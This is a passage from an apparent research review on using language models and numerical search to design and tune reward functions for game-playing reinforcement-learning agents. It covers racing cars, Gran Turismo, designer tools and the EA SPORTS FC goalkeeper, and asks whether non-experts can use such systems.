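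The check replays a recorded moment twice, once with the chef acting and once with the chef standing still, and subtracts the second reward from the first. For picking up a worthless soup, the difference was +5 when it should have been negative. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, used these measurements to revise the reward. Its first revision penalised worthless soups. The chefs stopped making them but didn't deliver any good soups either.

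The reward's second fault was that it gave a bonus only to the chef who put ingredients in the pot, although another chef had to pass them across a counter. When the model shared some of this bonus with the supplier, the return in development rose from 0 to 110.7, and another revision raised it to 128.7. The researchers later gave the whole bonus back to the cook while keeping the team's total the same, and the return fell to 0.4. Statistics on the team's total reward could not have revealed this fault.

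On new seeds, agents averaged 87.2 when trained on the repaired reward and 37.3 when trained on the reward that the same model and tools produced without the check. The researchers ran only one search with the check and one without, so luck may explain part of the difference. In another kitchen, the averages were much closer, at 380.4 and 372.1, because the model dealt with the recipe problem without the check. The check also requires someone to specify in advance which soups are worthless.

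Short training runs can miss faults in a reward, and they can also lead to good rewards being rejected. When Wang and colleagues lengthened the trial runs from 300 to 500 to 800 episodes, average final success on three puzzles rose from 62% to 78% to 96%, though they used only three seeds per puzzle.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHyVE*, found a related problem when training a robot arm to open a cabinet. At several points in training, they copied the agent and compared rewards by training each copy briefly on a different one. Early comparisons were unstable or favoured a reward with many hints, while later ones favoured a reward closer to the task. Starting with the reward with many hints and then switching to the one closer to the task gave a final success rate of 16.3%, compared with 2.2% for the latter alone.

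Agents trained only on the second reward peaked at 21.5% before falling back, so a search that records only each run's best result would greatly overrate that reward.

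## Would a numerical search do as well, and what does each retuning cost?

If a reward's features are sound and only their weights are wrong, a studio has the simpler, purely numerical problem of finding the weights that produce the highest-scoring agent. A search program can propose weights, train an agent with them and use its score to choose the next ones. The language model in the Electronic Arts loop does the same job, so the case for using it depends on evidence that it finds better weights or needs fewer training runs.

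### Three ways to search for weights

Grid search tries every combination of a few values for each weight. With seven values per weight, it takes 7 runs for one weight, 49 for two and 343 for three. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, ran all three searches at the games company Ubisoft. Their agent had to reach a goal in a small arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. Each of these three percentage requirements had its own penalty weight.

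When the marker requirement was the only one, every weight satisfied it and many also gave good navigation. When the lava requirement was added, 2 of 49 agents met both requirements and navigated well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 agents met them all and navigated well. The researchers trained only one agent per setting, so bad luck may explain some failures, but clearly few settings worked. Someone picking at random from the 49 settings would need 17 tries for an even chance of finding one of the two that succeeded.

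For the Electronic Arts car, a grid search with seven values per weight would take 343 settings, even with the speed weight fixed at 1. The human expert mostly varied the off-road penalty alone, and knowing to search that weight was much of the difficulty. Seven values for the penalty, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100, would include 46, which is close to the 50 that gave the expert's best result.

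Bayesian optimisation uses earlier results to decide where to look next. It fits a statistical model that gives a predicted score μ and an uncertainty σ for any set of weights. It then picks the weights with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far, y*:

EI = σ[φ(z) + zΦ(z)], where z = (μ − y*) / σ

Here φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. Suppose the best weights so far gave 74% successful laps, and the model predicts 76% ± 2 for a nearby setting and 70% ± 15 for a distant one. The expected improvements are 2.2 and 4.2 points, so the method tries the distant setting, even though its predicted score is lower.

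Bayesian optimisation needs data before its statistical model is useful. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues, 2026) uses a common software package that begins with ten random trials by default. The Electronic Arts loop tries only six sets of weights, so on the same budget this version of Bayesian optimisation would choose every set at random.

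Population-based training runs many agents at once, each with its own reward weights. At intervals, it replaces the worst agents with copies of the best and slightly changes the copies' reward weights. A population of 20 uses about as much compute as 20 training runs but takes only as long as one if the studio has enough machines. The method needs a score partway through training. Its best agent has learned under a sequence of different reward weights, so training a new agent on the final ones may not reproduce it.

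In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) used a numerical search to tune three to seven reward weights on four simulated tasks, together with training settings such as the learning rate. The search stopped many candidates after a ninth or a third of a full training run and trained the promising ones to the end. Each search still used as much training as 133 full runs with the PPO algorithm, or 80 with SAC. A search took about 4 hours with PPO on Lunar Lander and 120 hours with SAC on a task where a robot arm wipes a table. The best reward weights often depended on the training settings, as Booth and colleagues had found in Hungry Thirsty.

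All three kinds of search need a single number to maximise. For a racing game, this could be the number of laps an agent completes in a fixed time. Dierkes and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation of the score from its average, which favours consistent agents. The language model at Electronic Arts instead takes several statistics as input, so nobody has to write a formula for combining them.

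Where no such number exists, a vision-language model's preferences could supply one, as in Gran Turismo. A numerical search could then set the weights, and language would be used only to define good driving.

### Comparisons with a language model

Two studies have compared language models with Bayesian optimisation for tuning rewards, and Bayesian optimisation did better in both. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025), a language model writes the components of a reward and Bayesian optimisation sets the numbers. When the language model did both jobs, with the same number of training runs, the trained agents did worse on all three sets of robot tasks. The paper plots this result without stating the size of the gap.

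They also examined cases where a Eureka-style search made its reward worse. In three-quarters of them, the language model had changed only the reward's numbers, not its components. On one task, the model kept cycling through the same few values.

Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, reports that Bayesian optimisation converged 35% faster on average than a language model on Isaac Gym tasks and needed 25% less computation for comparable results. Mo gives no breakdown by task and no measure of uncertainty. The two studies are also not fully independent, since their methods are very similar and Mo has published with one of the other study's authors.

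Mo's method also tunes each reward term separately, according to how well the agent does on that aspect of the task. This could work badly for a racing car, because the right off-road penalty depends on the size of the speed reward.

Liu and colleagues found that MLREF kept an average of 64% of its performance when the language model set the weights alone. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because one task lowers the average. MLREF kept 94% on a running task and 84% on removing a bottle cap, but only 14% on stacking blocks. Even the full method was erratic at stacking, with a success rate of 31% and a standard deviation of 24 points.

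Research on tuning training settings, a similar numerical problem, has better controls. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave each of nine methods 24 hours of computing to tune a small language model. Among methods that chose values for the same 14 settings, the numerical ones clearly beat those that relied on a language model alone. Two of the language-model methods ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of their trials, about as often as random search (56%) and far more often than the best numerical method (11%), so they seemed to learn little from their failures.

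The best result came from a hybrid. A numerical optimiser proposed every setting, and on 30% of trials a language model received the optimiser's current estimates and could override its proposal. But most methods ran for around 300 trials or more, so these results are weak evidence about a loop that runs only six. The main experiments also used a mid-sized model with its reasoning mode off, and a stronger model might do better.

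Rodrigues and colleagues tested smaller budgets, with Claude Haiku tuning classifiers on eight datasets. The language model's first trial was a fixed default that the researchers had chosen, which made it appear to start far ahead of the numerical methods. When random search began with the same default, the language model led by 0.20 percentage points after two trials, had no lead after five, and trailed by 0.37 points after twelve.

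The Electronic Arts prompt gives the language model a similar advantage, because an expert wrote its guide to the features. A fair comparison would give a numerical search the same knowledge, in the form of sensible ranges and starting weights. None of these studies tunes a game's reward weights on a budget of six settings. A direct test could work like this:

1. Train racing agents on a grid of 343 weight settings with five seeds each, 1,715 runs in total, and store the results in a table.
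2. Let a language model, random search, Bayesian optimisation and a hybrid each look up six settings, then 12, then 24. Round each proposal to the nearest setting in the table.
3. Give every method the same starting weights and ranges, and judge them all by a score fixed in advance.
4. Repeat each search many times, which needs no further training.
5. Change the game, rebuild the table and search again from the old weights.

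Without the table, 20 repeats of all four methods would take 2,400 training runs for the six-setting budget alone. The last step would also show which methods can repair stale weights.

### Microsoft's tools for designers

A designer doesn't need a language model to avoid setting weights. Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* (2021) describes three tools that remove the need to set them. The team included the three researchers who had interviewed game developers the year before. In their test task, an agent had to go round two walls to reach a goal. When trained only to arrive quickly, it scraped along the walls, whereas a human player would probably take a more central path.

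The obvious fix is to penalize the agent for being near a wall, but the right weight for the penalty is hard to find. When the penalty was too heavy, the agent steered much too far from the walls. In one badly balanced version, it ignored the goal and went to the point farthest from the walls.

The first tool learns the style from comparisons:

1. An agent that can already reach the goal produces a set of recorded paths.
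2. The designer sees two segments side by side and chooses the left, the right or "even".
3. A neural network learns to predict a style reward from these choices.
4. Training continues with the style reward added to the original task reward.
5. The updated agent produces new paths for the designer to compare.

The agent took the desired path after 50 comparisons. Because it had already been trained to reach the goal, further training only had to add the style, which takes far less time than starting from scratch. Designers could also give the same base agent different styles.

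The second tool is potential-based shaping. At first, the style reward outweighed the task reward and the agent stopped reaching the goal. The researchers then subtracted the previous step's style reward at every step, and the agent kept both its speed and its style.

This success is slightly puzzling, because exact potential-based shaping leaves the fastest path as the best one. A fully trained agent should therefore go back to scraping the walls. One explanation is that training stopped before it did. Another is the discount factor, which the researchers' description leaves out. If Φ(s) is the style reward in state s, then

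Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s')

The bracketed expression is exact potential-based shaping, and the last term is an ordinary reward for style. With γ = 0.99, that term equals 1% of the style reward at each step, which may be enough to move the agent off the wall but too little to divert it from the goal.

With the third tool, the designer sets a limit they can understand instead of a weight. If the task reward is −1 per second, a total of −15 means the agent took 15 seconds, so the designer can set the slowest acceptable time. A scheduler then adjusts the style weight during training. The weight is at its maximum when the agent is as fast as it was at the start, and falls linearly to zero as the agent slows to the limit. For an agent that started at 10 seconds and has a limit of 15, the weight at 12 seconds is (15 − 12) / (15 − 10), or 60% of the maximum.

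The researchers tested five limits on the task reward. The scheduler kept the agent within each one, and looser limits let the agent move farther from the walls. When the limit was set at the agent's starting performance, the agent had no time to spare and hardly changed its path. The researchers acted as the designer themselves, on one navigation task, and did not run a user study.

Roy and colleagues apply the same idea to several requirements at once. The designer states how often each unwanted behaviour may occur, and its weight λ adjusts during training:

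λ ← max(0, λ + η(J − d))

J is how often the behaviour occurs, d is the limit and η sets the size of each adjustment. If the car is allowed off the road for 1% of steps but is off it for 5%, the penalty grows. Once the car is within the limit, the penalty shrinks and training can focus on speed.

A limit can still work after a change that means a penalty weight needs retuning. In the earlier racing example, the speed boost made the old fall penalty too small, but a limit of 0.02 falls per lap, the careful driver's average, would have favoured careful driving both before and after the boost. Limits can need retuning too. On the narrow bridge, the careful driver falls 1.6 times per lap, so only a parked car meets the old limit.

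### Behaviour that no weights can produce

Some trade-offs cannot be achieved with any choice of weights. Suppose a racing agent can learn three styles, which earn different points per lap for overtaking and clean driving. The last three columns show the weighted totals when overtaking has weight w and clean driving has weight 1 − w.

| Style | Overtaking | Clean driving | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
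|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Defensive | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The balanced style earns 4 at every value of w, while at least one other style earns 5 or more. As w rises, the best style switches from defensive to aggressive at 0.5, so a designer who wants balanced driving cannot get it by tuning these weights.

The balanced style loses because an agent that is aggressive on half its laps and defensive on the rest averages 5 points for each feature. Setting a minimum average has the same weakness. If the designer asks for an average of at least 4 points for clean driving and as much overtaking as possible, an agent can meet this request by being aggressive on 60% of laps and defensive on 40%, which averages 6 points for overtaking and 4 for clean driving.

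The reward needs a new feature, such as the lower of the two scores on each lap. Balanced driving then earns 4 and the other styles earn 0.

### The cost of one retuning

The searches described so far differ greatly in how much training they use and in what they need to judge the results:

| Search | What it tunes | Training | How it judges agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues' largest grid | Three weights | 343 runs | Task return and three limits |
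| Dierkes and colleagues with PPO | Three or four weights and four training settings | Equal to 133 full runs | One task score |
| Afonso and colleagues | Four weights | Six settings on five seeds | Several statistics |
| Ma and colleagues, Gran Turismo | Reward code and weights | 20 short runs and 3 full ones | A model's preferences and a person's comments |

The Electronic Arts loop takes 30 training runs if each seed requires training a new agent, or six if the seeds only vary the test laps. Afonso and colleagues don't give training times. If a run took two hours, as it does for the *Battlefield 6* soldiers, 30 runs would take 60 machine-hours, or 12 hours on five machines. If a run took 12 hours, as it does for the football goalkeeper, 30 runs would take three days on the same five machines.

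Retuning takes far more machine time in Gran Turismo because the agents learn by playing on real consoles. Training GT Sophy for 1,500 epochs, or nine million training steps, takes about ten days on one A100 graphics processor and twelve PlayStation 4s. At that rate, a 300-epoch candidate takes about two days. Four rounds of five candidates take 40 GPU-days and the three final agents add 30, for a total of 70 GPU-days. With twelve consoles per GPU, that is also 840 console-days.

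A numerical search would also need many GPU-days of training. Ten random trials of 300 epochs would use 20 GPU-days before Bayesian optimisation could use their results to choose the next trial, and 133 trials of that length would use 266 GPU-days. In a game that changes daily, either kind of search could be out of date before it finished.

Some of this training is avoidable. Microsoft Research continued training an existing agent, and Ma and colleagues let new candidates learn from the stored experience of the previous round's best agent. Shorter training runs save more, but they increase the risk of misjudging a reward.

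### Agents that need no retraining

An agent could instead learn to follow many different weights. Abels and colleagues did this in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) with a network that takes both the state s and the weights w as input. For each action a, the network predicts a list of future feature totals, Q(s, a, w), and the agent picks the action with the highest weighted sum of those totals.

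Suppose the network predicts a speed total of 9 and 0.1 trips off the road if the car accelerates, and 6 and 0 if it brakes. With weights of 1 and −10, accelerating scores 8 and braking 6, so the car accelerates. With an off-road weight of −50, accelerating scores 4 and the car brakes. (In practice the predictions also depend on the weights.)

The designer could change the weights and see the result immediately. A language model or a numerical search could test hundreds of settings by running laps, without retraining the agent each time. But the agent must first practise with a wide range of weights, and it can't respond to a feature that was missing from its training. The limits of weighted sums still apply.

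Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, do not need a fixed list of features. Before anyone specifies a task, the agent learns two functions, F and B, whose product F(s, a, z)·B(s') estimates how much time it will spend in each later state s' after taking action a. The vector z identifies one of many behaviours the agent has learned. When a designer supplies a reward r, the program calculates

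z = average of r(s')B(s') over recorded states

The predicted return of an action is then F(s, a, z)·z, and the agent picks the action with the highest value. Calculating z takes one pass through the recordings and no training.

In *RL Zero* (Sikchi and colleagues, 2024), a video model generates frames of the behaviour described in an instruction. The system matches these to the most similar frames in the agent's own recordings, then finds the learned behaviour that best imitates the matched sequence. Nobody writes a reward, but the result depends on how well the generated frames match the instruction and on whether the recordings contain anything similar.

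These methods adapt much better to a new request than to a change in the game itself. F and Q both predict where actions lead, and they learned to do so under the old physics. If an update doubles the car's braking distance, the agent will still predict that it can stop in time, whatever weights or instructions the designer gives it.

Bobrin and colleagues (2025) tested this problem in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*. They found that standard forward-backward agents could not produce reasonable policies when they learned from environments with different dynamics, because the behaviours interfered with one another. Adding a network that infers the current dynamics from recent experience raised returns by up to a factor of two, including under dynamics the agent had not seen. A studio could apply this by varying speed, grip and braking during training,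 but it would have to anticipate the kinds of changes later updates might bring.

For now, such agents look most useful when designers want many styles from a stable version of a game. After a major change to the physics, the studio would likely have to repeat the initial training. This would probably take longer than training for a single reward, but the new agent could serve every later request for that version.

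## Can someone who knows no reinforcement learning use these systems?

Anyone can write an instruction such as "drive as fast as possible", but before it can be used to train an agent, someone has to describe what the game can measure, decide how to judge the result and set up the training. Someone also has to correct the agent when it learns the wrong thing. A designer who knows no reinforcement learning can work alone only if software does these jobs or an expert has done them beforehand.

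### Who did the rest of the work

The table shows who did each job in the published tests of four systems.

| System | Features or state description | Statistics or judge | Training settings | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic Arts loop | Researchers described four existing features | Researchers chose the statistics | Researchers | o3, using the statistics |
| Eureka | Source code of existing benchmarks | A fitness metric supplied with each task | Settings chosen to suit human-written rewards | GPT-4, using training records |
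| Gran Turismo | Researchers named and commented the variables | GPT-4.1, using video and game data | Researchers, following GT Sophy's method | One of the researchers, in writing |
| ROOT | Researchers described the robot's body, sensors and actions | Gemini 3.1 Pro, using video, plus measurements that researchers defined | Researchers | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |

In all four cases, specialists provided the training settings and described the game or robot. Only ROOT used models for both judging and correcting, and its prompts contained a good deal of reward design. For the trot and the pace, Sadikoglu and colleagues required every reward to have 6 to 12 components. Five were mandatory, covering the body's orientation and height, the time each foot spends in the air, the order in which the feet touch the ground and the sideways spacing between them. An expert had to write this list, although a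 user who asks for a trot would never see it.

Writing the request also took knowledge of the task. ROOT's instruction for a trot explained that diagonally opposite legs move together and named the two pairs. A rider could have written that without knowing any reinforcement learning.

Much of the expert's work only has to happen once. Suppose preparing a system takes an expert six days, and tuning each new behaviour by hand takes two. The system then saves expert time from the fourth request onwards, as long as the requests don't need the expert's help. The expert would be needed again if a game update changed what a feature measures. A failed training run might also require the expert, since a designer watching the car can't easily tell a bad reward from an unlucky random seed.

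### A study with 30 outside raters

Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, had people with no special expertise judge whether agents followed written instructions. Their method, Language to Hierarchical Rewards, is for agents that make decisions at two levels. One policy picks a subtask, such as fetching a box, and another picks the individual moves. A language model writes an extra reward for each level:

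- r_H(o⁻, s, o) scores the choice of subtask o in state s, after the previous subtask o⁻
- r_L(s, o, a) scores the action a while the agent is working on subtask o

An ordinary reward r(s, a) doesn't take either subtask as an input, which matters for some instructions. In Rescue World, a grid where the agent delivers supplies, the agent had to finish delivering one type of supply before starting on the other, and avoid yellow danger zones while making a delivery. The state includes what the agent is carrying but not what it delivered last, so r(s, a) can't depend on the last delivery.

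In one published example, the language model wrote an ordinary reward that set the last delivered type to −1, with a comment that the real value would be inferred from context. No object type has that number, so the agent could never receive the bonus for continuing to deliver the same type. The two-level reward could look up the previous subtask instead.

The researchers recruited 40 people in the United States through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. They excluded anyone who incorrectly answered questions about the written instructions, which left 30 people aged 20 to 67. Half watched videos of Rescue World, and the other half watched an agent prepare a salad, chopping the tomato first, then the onion, then the lettuce. Each person saw two or three agents trained with each kind of reward, without knowing which was which, and rated how well each agent followed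 the instructions from 1 to 5.

| Instruction | Two-level reward | Ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue World: finish one type of supply first | 4.76 | 2.42 |
| Rescue World: overall | 4.64 | 3.46 |
| Kitchen: chop in the right order | 4.47 | 1.70 |

The ratings for avoiding danger zones were similar, as one would expect, because the state shows whether the agent is carrying something.

Part of the gap in Rescue World arises because the state didn't include the last delivery. An expert could have added it, and an ordinary reward could then have expressed the rule. The kitchen is a fairer comparison because its state contained everything the reward needed. Even there, an ordinary reward had to use coordinates to identify which ingredient the agent was chopping, and only one of the language model's attempts got the order right. Participants saw only agents that completed the task, so their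 ratings leave out every reward that prevented the agent from finishing.

The ratings are good evidence that people recognised the requested behaviour, but not that they could have requested it themselves, because the researchers wrote all the instructions and some of the wording took expertise. In a third test, which had no human raters, an agent carried apples and eggs to a sink. The researchers prompted the language model to penalise the agent for coming within 1.5 metres of a stool when dealing with an egg, the same distance they used in their own scoring code.

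That prompt also included advice on the size of the bonus for alternating between apples and eggs, which had to be much larger than the total step penalty but smaller than the reward for the task. Reaching an object or the sink could take 30 steps at a penalty of 0.1 each, or 3 points, and placing an object in the sink earned 10. The bonus therefore had to be well above 3 and below 10, and working out that range is reward design even when the result is written in English.

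### Who has tried writing the instructions?

The negotiation study by Kwon and colleagues comes closest to a test with outside users. Its ten participants decided for themselves what they wanted, but they expressed it through labelled examples rather than in a single sentence.

The better-known systems for games have weaker evidence on this point. Afonso and colleagues compared their loop with one human expert and did not test it with game designers. In the studies of Gran Turismo, Text2Reward and Microsoft's tools, the researchers acted as the designers. ROOT's outside raters only compared finished videos. Other research teams have run Eureka, but they were specialists using it as a baseline on benchmark tasks.

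These experiments therefore can't show how often a designer would get the behaviour they had in mind, or how many attempts it would take. In a useful trial, designers would write and revise their own requests for a game they know, and researchers would count how often the designers needed an engineer.

People who don't program can also guide an agent by demonstrating what it should do. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning to Inform the Design of Computer Games*, proposed training game-testing agents to imitate recorded play, which requires no specialist knowledge of machine learning. Industry experts in their user study considered this a valid way to check a game but raised several unsolved problems. A demonstration specifies many details that a sentence leaves out, such as how close to the edge of the road a car should drive. However, designers can only demonstrate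 behaviour they can perform themselves.

### Why is one sentence rarely enough?

"Drive as fast as possible" sounds complete because people fill in the rest from experience. A reward function needs a definite answer to each of these questions:

| Question | Some possible answers |
|---|---|
| What does "fast" measure? | Top speed, average speed or lap time |
| Which laps count? | The best lap, all completed laps or every attempt |
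| Where may the car drive? | On the road only, slightly over the edge or across the grass |
| How should it treat other cars? | Avoid all contact, accept light contact or push through |
| How should the driving look? | Anything that works, or smooth steering like a person's |
| Where must it work? | On this track in this car, or on any track in any car |

Ranking drivers by average speed can give a different result from ranking them by lap time. A car that averages 42 metres per second along a wide, 1,100-metre line takes 26.2 seconds to complete a lap, while one that averages 40 metres per second along a 1,000-metre line takes 25 seconds.

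Deciding which laps count matters even more. Suppose one driver laps in 20 seconds but crashes halfway round on half its attempts. It averages one crash per completed lap, so each completed lap takes 30 seconds of driving. A driver who always finishes in 24 seconds has a slower best lap but completes more laps in an hour.

The Electronic Arts results contain a small example of this choice. Between o3's fourth and fifth rounds of feedback, the share of completed laps rose from 76.8% to 80.4%, but successful laps became slightly slower, at 855 steps instead of 852. A designer who cared only about speed would pick the fourth round, and one who wanted reliable laps would pick the fifth. (Both differences are small enough to be chance.)

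People tend to leave out constraints that seem obvious to them, and the harm this does depends on how the system handles omissions. The Electronic Arts prompt gives a weight of 0 to anything the request doesn't mention, so a designer who forgot to say that the car should stay on the road would switch off the off-road penalty.

In Gran Turismo, GPT-4o filled in a vague request for sportsmanship by adding reward terms for collisions and leaving the track. This works well when a game follows conventions covered in the model's training data. It could go wrong in a game where ramming other cars is part of the appeal.

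A language model could list the open questions and let the designer answer them before training starts. This would take almost no time or compute compared with a training run. ROOT comes close to this, since it first expands the request into a longer specification that includes likely failures. The published procedure passes that specification straight to the next step, but a designer could read and correct it first.

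Some preferences only become clear once users can watch a trained agent. Ma and colleagues say that Gran Turismo users refine their idea of a good driver by seeing what the trained agents do. Electronic Arts had the same experience with its football goalkeeper. According to Sestini and colleagues, the team found it relatively easy to train an early version that beat the game's existing goalkeeper. A request for "a goalkeeper who saves as many shots as possible" would have described this version, but its jittery movements made it less believable and less fun to play against. With expert advice, the team realised that smooth movement mattered more than pure performance.

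### The goalkeeper in EA SPORTS FC

A person who knows the desired behaviour can shape an agent in a commercial game without writing its reward, as a professional goalkeeper did when advising Electronic Arts. The goalkeeper explained, for example, that a keeper facing a lone striker should "close the space". The engineers had to decide how to measure such behaviours and how much each should count in the reward.

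Experts also helped define what the finished agent had to do. The team built a suite of 344 tests, each with a starting situation and a condition to check. In one, a striker threatens the right-hand post, and the goalkeeper passes the test if it moves towards that post. Writing the condition takes football knowledge and some programming, but no knowledge of how the agent learns. When testers found a new problem, the team added a test for it so that they would notice if it returned after retraining.

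The trained agent passed 91.5% of the tests and the game's hand-coded goalkeeper passed 94.0%, a difference of about nine tests. The team had written the original suite for the hand-coded goalkeeper, which gave that goalkeeper an advantage. In a separate trial, an experienced player faced both goalkeepers without knowing which was which. The trained agent conceded at a rate of 25.25%, compared with 29.10% for the hand-coded one. That gap could easily be luck, but the player found the trained agent's movement much more realistic.

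To repair a failure, the team kept the same reward and trained new networks on the problem situation for 200,000 steps, a third of the original training. Half of each batch of data came from that situation and half from earlier experience, to help the agent keep its existing skills. Each repair took three to six hours.

Sestini and colleagues repaired three especially difficult situations one after another. The table shows the success rates after each repair.

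| Situation | Before | After repair 1 | After repair 2 | After repair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last phase of normal training | 90.0% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Problem 1 | 28.4% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 69.0% |
| Problem 2 | 13.8% | 0.1% | 60.4% | 49.2% |
| Problem 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.0% |

The agent improved overall in all three problem situations, and its normal play suffered little. But the first repair eliminated the agent's skill in the second situation, and later repairs undid some of its recent gains. The third situation reached only 14%, which the researchers consider close to the best possible because it is so hard for the goalkeeper.

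A designer still has to make decisions such as whether to keep the third repair. It added 13.9 points in the third situation but took away 11.2 in the second, so the average over all four rows rose only from 54.8% to 55.2%. The choice depends on how often each situation comes up in a match and how bad the failure looks to players. The researchers repaired only the best of their five trained agents, so it is unclear how well the repairs would work on a weaker one.

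EA (2026) announced that goalkeepers trained in this way appear in *EA SPORTS FC 26*. The company describes the process as designer-first, with overnight training and a way for designers to give feedback. Designers did judge the behaviour, but specialists still built and ran the training.

### What would a language model replace?

In the goalkeeper project, a language model could translate the professional's answers into a reward in place of the engineers. It might also turn a tester's note, such as "the keeper leaves the near post open at corners", into a training scenario and a test condition. The team's records would allow a good experiment, in which researchers give a language model the professional's descriptions, train agents on the reward it writes, and run them through the same 344 tests as the engineers' version.

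The project would still need the professional and the testers, because somebody has to know what good goalkeeping looks like. It would also need engineers for work that has little to do with the reward, such as making the agent fast enough for the game. The game allows 200 microseconds for each decision, including time to collect the agent's observations, so Sestini and colleagues chose a small network that takes 170 microseconds on the slowest hardware they tested.

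EA credits reinforcement learning for the released goalkeeper and does not mention a language model. Experts also designed the reward for Sony AI's GT Sophy, the other commercial-grade agent in these studies. None of the studies identifies a released game whose rewards come from a language model, but studios don't have to disclose how they train their characters, so one may exist.
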